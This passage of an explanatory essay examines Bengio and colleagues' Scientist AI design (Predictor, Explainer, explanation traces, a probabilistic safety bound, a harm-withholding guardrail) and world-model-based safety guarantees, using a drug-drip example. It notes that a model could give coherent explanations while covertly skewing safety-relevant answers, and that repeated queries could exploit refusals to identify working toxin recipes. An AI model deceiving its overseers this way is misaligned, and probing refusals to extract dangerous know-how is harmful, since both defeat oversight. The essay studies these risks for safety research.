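The 2026 design deals with the same problem differently. Its central part, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates this with the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and a probability of 0.05. The training data separate facts from claims. A measurement counts as a fact, but a sentence from a website enters only as the fact that somebody wrote it, and the Predictor has to estimate how likely the sentence is to be true.

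A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that bear on the question. The Predictor assigns probabilities to them and uses them to reach its answer. For the drip, the Explainer might propose "the enzyme that removes this drug saturates at high levels". Suppose the Predictor gives that statement a probability of 50%, and puts the chance of a dangerous level at 98% if it is true and 2% if it is false. The answer is then

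$$0.5 \times 0.98 + 0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.50$$

In practice the system would sample several sets of statements and average the results. It can return the statements with the answer as an "explanation trace".

The trace keeps some advantages of a formula. A pharmacologist can dispute the statement about the enzyme, or test it in a laboratory, without understanding the Predictor. Anyone can check the arithmetic, and could easily see the contradiction if the system had reported 5% alongside these figures. Bengio and colleagues say that training would penalise such inconsistencies, so the statements should contribute to the answer rather than being added afterwards.

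But the trace, unlike a formula, cannot generate predictions on its own. A doctor can use 10x/(20 + x) to calculate the removal rate at any level and check the drip with a pocket calculator, while the statement that the enzyme saturates gives no rate. The Predictor supplies the step from that statement to 98%, so a reader who distrusts the Predictor cannot repeat the step. In the tests by Xie's group, too, a true mechanism described only in words was less useful for prediction than one with equations and numbers.

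Words in the Scientist AI's theories also have a less secure meaning than variables in symbolic regression. The variable x is a column in a table, whereas "saturates" means whatever the network has learned it to mean. Bengio and colleagues argue that a meaning private to the network would fit badly with paraphrases, translations, measurements and everything else in the data. They present this as an assumption that people should test in any working system.

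Their statements may include mathematics and code, so the Explainer could put the drug formula itself into a trace, which would give the reader most of what a description in words leaves out. The design doesn't require this, and the Predictor can also answer without a trace.

A good trace also does not rule out deception. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report the information it actually holds, is only partly solved. Part of the network could in principle produce coherent explanations while skewing the answers that matter for safety.

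### What the safety argument covers

The mathematical safety argument does not depend on anyone reading the explanations. It relies on how the Predictor learns. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers, so it has no direct reason to develop goals. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the risk of a chosen harm above a set limit. They prove that

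$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous Predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

R is defined by grouping the possible Predictors, before any training, by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the risk would be at most one in a million.

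The proof is a few lines of algebra, so how useful the result is depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be calculated directly in practice. Experiments could show that R is too large but not certify that it is small.

They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each misjudgement has a 1% chance and all are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They say the theorem does not assume independence and the number is only an illustration.

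Real errors often share a cause. A Predictor that wrongly dismissed the statement about the enzyme would approve the drip for every patient, so one mistake would cause 10,000 wrong answers. Such dangerous Predictors could be far more common than the illustration suggests. Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that need many errors or very large ones, so they could reply that it doesn't cover this case. Explicit statements would help here, because an expert who spotted the one false statement could explain all 10,000 errors.

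The argument also does not cover people who misuse an honest Predictor, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, deliberately skewed data, hostile queries, agents built around the Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. Safety here is relative to what the data imply, so if the data and the prior favour the proportional law, a Predictor that approves the drip is behaving as intended.

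Nobody can yet test the full design. The 2026 paper lists requirements for the step that separates facts from claims but does not give a finished algorithm. Podcast host Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Bengio recorded in April 2026, notes that critics expect the approach to be less solid in practice than in theory and fear it will come too late to matter. Bengio replies that the stakes justify trying several approaches at once.

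### When a true theory is dangerous

A theory that passes every test can still do harm. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it will. Before releasing this number, the system compares the chance of harm if it answers with the chance if it stays silent. In the example, the chance of harm is 30% if it answers. If the chance were 1% with silence, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the system would withhold the number and return only a symbol meaning "no prediction".

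The refusal may itself reveal information. If the system reports low probabilities for recipes that fail but refuses to answer about those that work, a user who submits many recipes can learn which are worth trying. Bengio and colleagues note that cases where withholding an answer carries its own risk need separate analysis. Refusing every question about toxins would prevent this leak, but it would also withhold useful answers.

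The guardrail also works only while the knowledge stays inside the system. Once a formula is public, anyone can test it or use it without the AI. Outside scientists cannot check a theory that the system withholds, so for dangerous subjects, open scrutiny conflicts with preventing misuse. Vetted reviewers could see the withheld theories, as happens with some classified research, but everyone else would then have to trust the reviewers.

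Bengio told Wiblin that his guarantee covers what an AI does of its own accord and does not stop bad people from misusing the AI. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize power is more likely than people losing control of AI by accident, partly because he sees a technical solution to the second problem. Someone could also remove the guardrail. He therefore wants international agreements as well as safer designs.

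### Guarantees that depend on a model of the world

In mathematics, a reader can rely on a certificate instead of trusting the system that produced it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a family of approaches that aim for something similar for the behavior of AI systems. In these approaches, a world model describes how the AI system's environment behaves, a safety specification states what must not happen, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

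In the drip example, the world model is the proportional law, with the constant allowed to lie anywhere between 0.40 and 0.52 to be cautious. The specification is that the drug level never exceeds 40. At a level of 30, the body removes at least 0.40 × 30 = 12 milligrams per litre an hour, which is as much as the drip adds, so a level that starts below 30 can never rise above 30. The proof is correct and takes one line to check, but the drip would still poison the patient because the real removal rate levels off.

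Dalrymple and colleagues recommend that models err on the side of caution and cover every future effect that matters to the specification. In this example, a model that allowed for a removal constant of 0.17 at a level of 40 would lead the verifier to reject the drip, but whoever wrote the model would first need to suspect saturation.

An explicit world model makes people more likely to suspect a wrong assumption. A pharmacologist who reads "removal is proportional to the drug level" can object that no enzyme works without limit, but would not see the same assumption inside a neural network. This is a strong practical reason to want written theories, even in a system that comes with a proof.

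Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a world model only needs to describe enough for the specification in question. A few equations may be enough for a drip. An AI agent with internet access would need a model of how people and other software respond to its actions, and equation discovery has produced nothing close to that. The field's best programs for human behaviour only give probabilities for which of four keys a person will press next.
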